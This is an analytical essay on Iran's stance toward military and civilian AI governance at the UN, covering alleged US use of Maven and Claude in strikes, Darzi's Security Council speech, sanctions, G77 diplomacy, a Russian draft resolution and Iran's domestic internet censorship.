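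One strike hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to press accounts cited by Newsweek. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

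Outdated intelligence can cause a disaster without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after analysts had put the wrong building on a target list. AI may make such errors more likely by speeding up the work. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer for each, because planners probably prepared many targets before the war and several teams can work at once. Twenty teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour per target. Without figures from the Pentagon, nobody outside it can tell whether the human decision was a real check or a formality.

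An autonomous weapon does not need an officer to approve each strike. In AI-aided targeting with Maven, the system proposes targets, and an officer approves each strike before a missile or aircraft carries it out. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover Maven under the usual definitions.

This distinction is less clear than it looks, however. Several governments told the Secretary-General in 2024 that "nominal" human input, which does not materially affect the choice of target or the attack, does not count as human control. Governments that addressed the point also said that people need enough information about a system and its surroundings, and the ability to interrupt it. An officer who approved every suggestion without checking would not meet these conditions, even if the officer formally made the final decision. Iran could have used this argument, but its envoy made a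 different one at the UN.

### Darzi's statement to the Security Council

Gholamhossein Darzi, Iran's deputy permanent representative, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the militarisation of AI and its use as an instrument of aggression raised serious concerns, and cited the wars of June 2025 and February 2026. Darzi also warned that new technology was increasing the risks of escalation, miscalculation and civilian deaths. HispanTV, an Iranian state television channel, reported the speech in *Irán alerta sobre uso militar de IA* (2026).

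Darzi told the Council that published reports confirmed the American use of Maven and Claude, but did not claim that Iran had evidence of its own. According to RT en Español, Darzi said American forces had used the systems to identify and rank targets and to supply coordinates. Darzi reportedly also cited a figure of about 2,000 targets in four days. This figure needs some caution because it comes from NewsAgo's *Iran denounces U.S. use of AI in war* (2026), an AI-written digest that attributes it to CBS News.

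Iran's specific allegations lack independent verification, as International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) pointed out. The general claim that American forces were using AI is much better supported, since Cooper had confirmed it in March. How much each product contributed to particular strikes, including the one on Minab, remains unproven.

Darzi asked for individual criminal accountability and full compensation from the United States, and urged the UN to set rules for military AI. Darzi also repeated that states should use technology only for peaceful purposes. The dangers Darzi listed are similar to those in the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI, on which Iran abstained. The Security Council was unlikely to grant accountability or compensation, because the United States can veto its resolutions.

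### Can Iran rely on law it doubts?

Darzi told the Council that the United States and Israel must still answer for breaches of international law when they use sophisticated software or rely on private firms, according to International Business Times. His argument implies that the law applies to an attack whatever tools the attacker uses, but a year earlier Iran's delegate had called it premature to claim that international law fully applies to AI.

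This tension does not weaken most of Iran's case. The UN Charter restricts the use of force itself, so whether the attack on Iran was lawful does not depend on the software that chose the targets. The claim for compensation is also fairly simple in principle, because a state is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces whether an analyst or a program suggested the target.

The demand for individual criminal accountability is harder to meet. A prosecutor usually has to prove that the accused intended to attack civilians, or at least knew enough to be culpable. An officer who relied on old data and a software recommendation can plausibly claim an honest mistake, and a company's engineers are even further from the decision. Iran would be right to say that the law may need adapting here.

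Iran would also have trouble finding a court, because Iran, Israel and the United States are not members of the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory without joining, but the prosecutor could then examine Iranian conduct there too.

### Iran's own weapons

Iran also wants AI in its own weapons. Iranian state media said that the Abu Mahdi, a naval cruise missile that the armed forces received in July 2023, used AI to plan its flight path. The claim is as much advertising as information. Planning a missile's route is a military use of AI, though it is not the same as choosing a target.

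Iran's best-known military export is the Shahed drone, which Russia has used in large numbers against Ukraine. In November 2022 Iran admitted supplying Russia with a small number of drones but said it had sent them before the invasion. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. The transfers to Russia still complicate Iran's position, because Rahimi Majd said in the October 2025 speech that international law prohibits arms transfers to "aggressor and occupying powers", and most governments would put Russia in that category.

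Another part of the same speech is harder to reconcile with Iran's call for exclusively peaceful AI. Rahimi Majd described the right to make, buy and keep conventional arms for self-defence as inalienable, and said that it "cannot be restricted or undermined by any multilateral process". On this view, each state decides for itself what equipment its forces need. Two weeks later, Iran's delegate asked the same committee for binding rules on military AI.

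Iran could answer that a government exercises its sovereignty when it freely signs a treaty, which is probably why Iran insists on consensus. That answer works for rules Iran has agreed to. But if no multilateral process may restrict what a state considers necessary for its defence, the United States can claim the same right for Maven.

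## Who should govern civilian AI: sovereignty, access and Western dominance

Iran wants binding limits on military AI, but its leaders have been much more suspicious of limits on civilian AI. Ali Khamenei, who was Supreme Leader until his death on the first day of the 2026 war, explained why in a speech published on his website on 27 August 2024. He said that Iran's civilian and military departments already used AI, but only as end-users, while others controlled its "deep layers". He warned that if Iran failed to master those layers, other countries might set up an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Then "you will have to ask permission to use AI in certain matters", he said, according to the translation in MEMRI's *Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei* (2024), and he expected permission for other uses to be refused outright.

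This passage is close to what Iranian diplomats say in milder language, even though it comes from MEMRI, a Washington institute that translates Middle Eastern media and has a reputation for picking alarming passages.

### Would a regulator shut Iran out?

Others proposed such an agency before Khamenei did. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed one for the most powerful systems, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea a month later. In September 2026 Finland and Norway called for testing advanced models before release and for exploring an international institution. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that twenty-two leaders supported the appeal at its launch.

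The comparison with the IAEA is loose. The agency's inspectors check what a country does with its nuclear material, while exporting governments decide whether to sell it equipment. Iran is already refused AI technology without any international regulator. American law bars companies from selling it advanced chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there. An international AI agency might help Iran, because Iran could contest a refusal as a member, which it cannot do at the US Treasury.

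But an agency could also extend one country's refusals to every other country. If the Security Council or a treaty body decided who could train large models, China might have to enforce a decision against Iran that it can now ignore. Iran has reason to fear this after its experience with its nuclear programme.

Khamenei's solution, mastering every layer first, is much less realistic. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, using machines that almost nobody can build, and China has spent years and enormous sums trying to catch up. Iran has better prospects in software. Developers in several countries publish models that anyone can download, run and adapt without asking permission. Suppliers have never offered enriched uranium on such open terms. However, running these models for a whole country still takes a lot of chips.

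Khamenei's warning is also hard to reconcile with Iran's diplomacy on military AI. Iran's diplomats are asking for a treaty that would limit AI to peaceful purposes. Only a body like the one he feared could verify compliance, because its inspectors would need to look inside civilian laboratories, as the IAEA's do.

### Chemistry and the AI divide

Three months after the speech, Iran raised the same concern at the twenty-ninth annual conference of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, saying that no agreement on AI should "impede international trade and exchange of scientific and technological information". The delegation welcomed further discussion of AI's risks and opportunities, and said AI could help with protection against chemical weapons and the treatment of victims. It added that countries with the knowledge and money had a "special responsibility", and that the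 organisation should rely mainly on its member states for its studies.

Iran's legal case is stronger here than in its general claims about AI. Under Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members must not maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the treaty and would impede trade or knowledge in peaceful chemistry. The delegation borrowed that wording almost exactly. A program that designs medicines is fairly clearly chemical knowledge, so a member that refused to share one without good reason would at least need to explain its refusal.

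Governments sometimes have a good reason to restrict exports of AI software, because it can help design chemical weapons. In 2022, scientists at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed a drug-discovery program to select for toxicity instead of against it. In less than six hours it proposed some 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Making such a substance is far harder than designing it. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention protects only peaceful uses, but an exporter of software cannot easily tell whether a buyer's purposes are peaceful.

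The delegation also mentioned "technological gaps" between members. In its 2025 submission on military AI, Iran similarly warned of a gap between rich and poor countries. Many governments now call this the AI divide, meaning that some states can build and use advanced AI and others cannot. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

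### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports on the evidence, and governments discuss policy in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can license or forbid a model, so both are far weaker than an AI version of the IAEA would be.

Iran took part in the negotiations through the Group of 77 and China. Kenya negotiated for the bloc for eight months, and Iraq delivered its statement when the Assembly adopted the text. The Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus and asked for rules that respect "national sovereignty, equity, and transparency", but said its first priority was help with building skills and institutions. A month later, at the Dialogue's launch, the Group of 77 (2025) also asked for affordable financing, technology transfer and fair access to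 data. It wanted the panel's advice to help developing countries achieve "technological autonomy", a goal consistent with Khamenei's views.

Some of the Group's other wording is closer to what Iran resists in the resolutions on military AI. The Group praised AI "when used responsibly", asked for "trustworthy" systems consistent with international law, and welcomed companies and campaigners to the Dialogue.

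The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. They serve for three years and include two Americans and two Chinese, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue's first session that July, and it will meet again in New York in May 2027. The chairs published a summary of the first session, which falls short of the "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes" the Group had asked for and does not commit anyone to transferring technology.

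### What Iran's president and science minister said

Masoud Pezeshkian, Iran's president, did not mention AI in his General Assembly speech of 24 September 2025, the day the Security Council debated the subject. *Statement by His Excellency Mr. Masoud Pezeshkian* (Pezeshkian, 2025) is mainly about Gaza, the attacks on Iran that June and European efforts to restore UN sanctions. He came closest to discussing technology when he called for joint investment in "infrastructure and modern knowledge" in the Middle East.

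By September 2026 AI had become one of the General Assembly's main subjects, mentioned in 128 of 194 speeches, up from only five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Pezeshkian again concentrated on war, the nuclear programme, shipping and negotiations with Washington. A detailed account of his speech by Gooya News (2026), a Persian-language site critical of the government, does not mention AI. It does quote him as saying that Iran would not accept a few countries' monopoly on nuclear knowledge, an argument Iran first made about nuclear technology and now also makes about AI.

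With Iran at war and under sanctions, the president understandably has other priorities and leaves AI to lower-ranking officials, who use stronger language. A week before the 2026 speech, Press TV reported Iran's warning of an "invisible dictatorship", apparently from the science minister, and linked it to the wars in Gaza and Iran. When Iranian officials talk about domination through technology, they usually mean domination by foreign governments and companies. But the phrase would fit any power that uses AI to watch or steer people without their noticing, including a government that does this to its own citizens.

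### Joining China's organisation

Iran became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, according to Press TV's *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the body a year earlier, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He also offered to share Chinese experience and products with developing countries.

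Founding members can influence an organisation's rules before they are settled, a chance Khamenei feared Iran would miss. But a body that one great power designed and hosts fits poorly with Iran's demand that the UN take the central role. Iran could answer that China means to support the UN's work, not replace it. The Netherlands and South Korea could say much the same about their summits on military AI.

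Membership may not bring Iran many chips either. Chinese companies that depend on American technology or customers have been careful about Iran since 2017, when the telecoms manufacturer ZTE pleaded guilty to shipping American equipment there and agreed to penalties of up to $1.2 billion. Beijing can offer training, models and diplomatic support more easily than it can persuade its largest companies to risk American penalties.

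### The Russian draft

In November 2026 Russia asked the General Assembly's Second Committee to review the first year of the panel and the Dialogue. The draft resolution contained much of what Iran wants. It affirmed the UN's central coordinating role and stressed technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and cultural and linguistic diversity, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Sputnik Iran (2026), a Persian-language service of Russian state media, presented the draft as a challenge to Western dominance and noted that it left out military uses.

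The interest in language is well founded. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told the Security Council in 2025 that leading models perform worse in many languages other than English and reflect narrow cultural assumptions. Persian speakers have reason to care about this regardless of who governs Iran.

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, but the published totals do not show how Iran voted. Iran probably voted yes, given the draft's content, but it has abstained on other AI texts that contained provisions it wanted.

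Western governments objected partly to the procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before governments had properly discussed it, and Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. The American delegation said the text favoured particular technologies. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, mentioned complaints made during the talks about too much attention to open-source software. He said Russia had removed the most contentious passages and accused some opponents of not wanting to prioritise helping developing countries.

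That accusation does not explain why so many developing countries did not vote for Russia's AI draft. At the same meeting the committee approved a text on trade and development by 134 votes to 3, according to EconoTimes. The AI draft received only 79 votes in favour, so at least 55 of the Group of 77's 134 members did not vote for it. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue. Mexico voted for the draft but reminded the sponsors to respect the mandates of the two existing bodies.

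Iran wants AI rules made by consensus, but Russia relied on a majority in this vote, and a far smaller one than the Netherlands and South Korea had for their texts on military AI. If Iran voted yes, it accepted a method it rejects when others use it. The full Assembly is due to take up Russia's text in December.

### Washington, Beijing and the developing countries

The United States takes a position close to Khamenei's on international control of AI. Its delegate told the Security Council in September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", and argued that heavy regulation stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". A year later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

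Iran and the United States have both opposed an international office that grants permission. But the United States can do without one, because so much of the world's AI depends on American companies and chip designs, and the US government licenses exports itself. Iran gains nothing from the American position, which leaves the strongest country free to refuse exports.

China took the opposite side in the Council in 2026, as it had in 2025, when its vice-minister asked governments to agree on global rules and make AI inclusive. China's position suits Iran much better. But the two countries' interests still differ, because China is already a leading AI power and would help to write any strict rules. China can also bargain directly with the United States. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow US-China deal on AI incidents, made alongside the UN's slower talks. Such deals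 could produce the hierarchy that Iran fears, with China near the top.

Many developing countries share Iran's suspicion. Pakistan's foreign minister took seriously the calls to slow the most advanced AI, but said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", which is also Khamenei's worry. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Sierra Leone's foreign minister placed AI in a history of harmful inventions going back to the slave trade.

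These governments mostly treat the rich countries as partners they can bargain with. The Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI to its cobalt, and South Africa linked it to its minerals, which chip and battery makers need. India and Kenya signed a declaration on UN reform with the European Union and Canada the same week. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access without blaming anyone in particular.

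Iran's hostility to the West is partly ideological, but Iran also has different problems from countries such as Bangladesh and Zambia. Those countries lack money, equipment and trained people, and the Group of 77's proposals address those shortages. Iran has plenty of engineers, but American sanctions can block them from using American cloud services. A UN training fund would not restore that access, because only Washington can lift the sanctions. Iran can therefore agree with nearly everything the Group says without getting the sanctions relief it most needs.

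### Sovereignty at home

The usual objection to Iran's case is that a government that invokes sovereignty abroad can also use it to protect censorship and surveillance at home. Iran's record strongly supports this objection. The authorities blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2009, Telegram in 2018 and Instagram in 2022. They cut almost the whole country off the internet for about a week during protests in November 2019, and did so again in January 2026, during a crackdown in which more than 3,000 people died by the government's own count. In March 2025 a UN fact-finding mission reported that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to find women who broke headscarf rules.

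Iranian officials reply that every state polices its networks and that foreign companies are not a neutral alternative. On the day his AI speech appeared, Khamenei pointed out that France had just arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, and said that Iran too needed to enforce its laws online. Six months earlier, Meta had removed Khamenei's Facebook and Instagram accounts. In 2019 GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, restricted users in Iran because of American sanctions, and it lifted the restrictions only after it obtained a US licence in 2021.

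Foreign companies and governments have power over what Iranians can do online. American sanctions exemptions for communication tools, which Washington widened in 2022, help less than they might because many companies find it safer to avoid Iran than to work out what the law allows. A student in Tehran who cannot open an account with an AI company is harmed by a dispute she has no part in. I think Iran is right about that, and that a government that cares about Iranians' freedom should want them to have these tools.

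But sanctions did not make the Iranian government block Instagram or shut down the network during protests. The French comparison is also weak, because Durov could contest the charges in a court that the government does not control, while Iranians had no comparable way to challenge a shutdown. The shutdowns weaken Iran's own case for access, since researchers without a connection cannot download open models, which are the country's best way around American controls.

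Exporters should also respond differently to the two arguments. Facial-recognition software for the police could help the government find and punish women, so a supplier has good reason to refuse it. That reason does not apply to a model that reads medical scans or teaches mathematics in Persian. Broad sanctions distinguish poorly between these uses, and so does a broad claim to sovereignty, which would prevent outsiders from asking what the technology was for.

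At the Dialogue's launch the Group of 77 complained of a digital divide "within and between countries", and Iran has both kinds. In November 2025 X, formerly Twitter, began to show where its users were connecting from, and Iranians discovered that many officials and state journalists had unfiltered access to the site, which the government blocks for the general public. Ordinary Iranians use software that evades the filters, or apply for exemptions that the authorities grant to certain professions.
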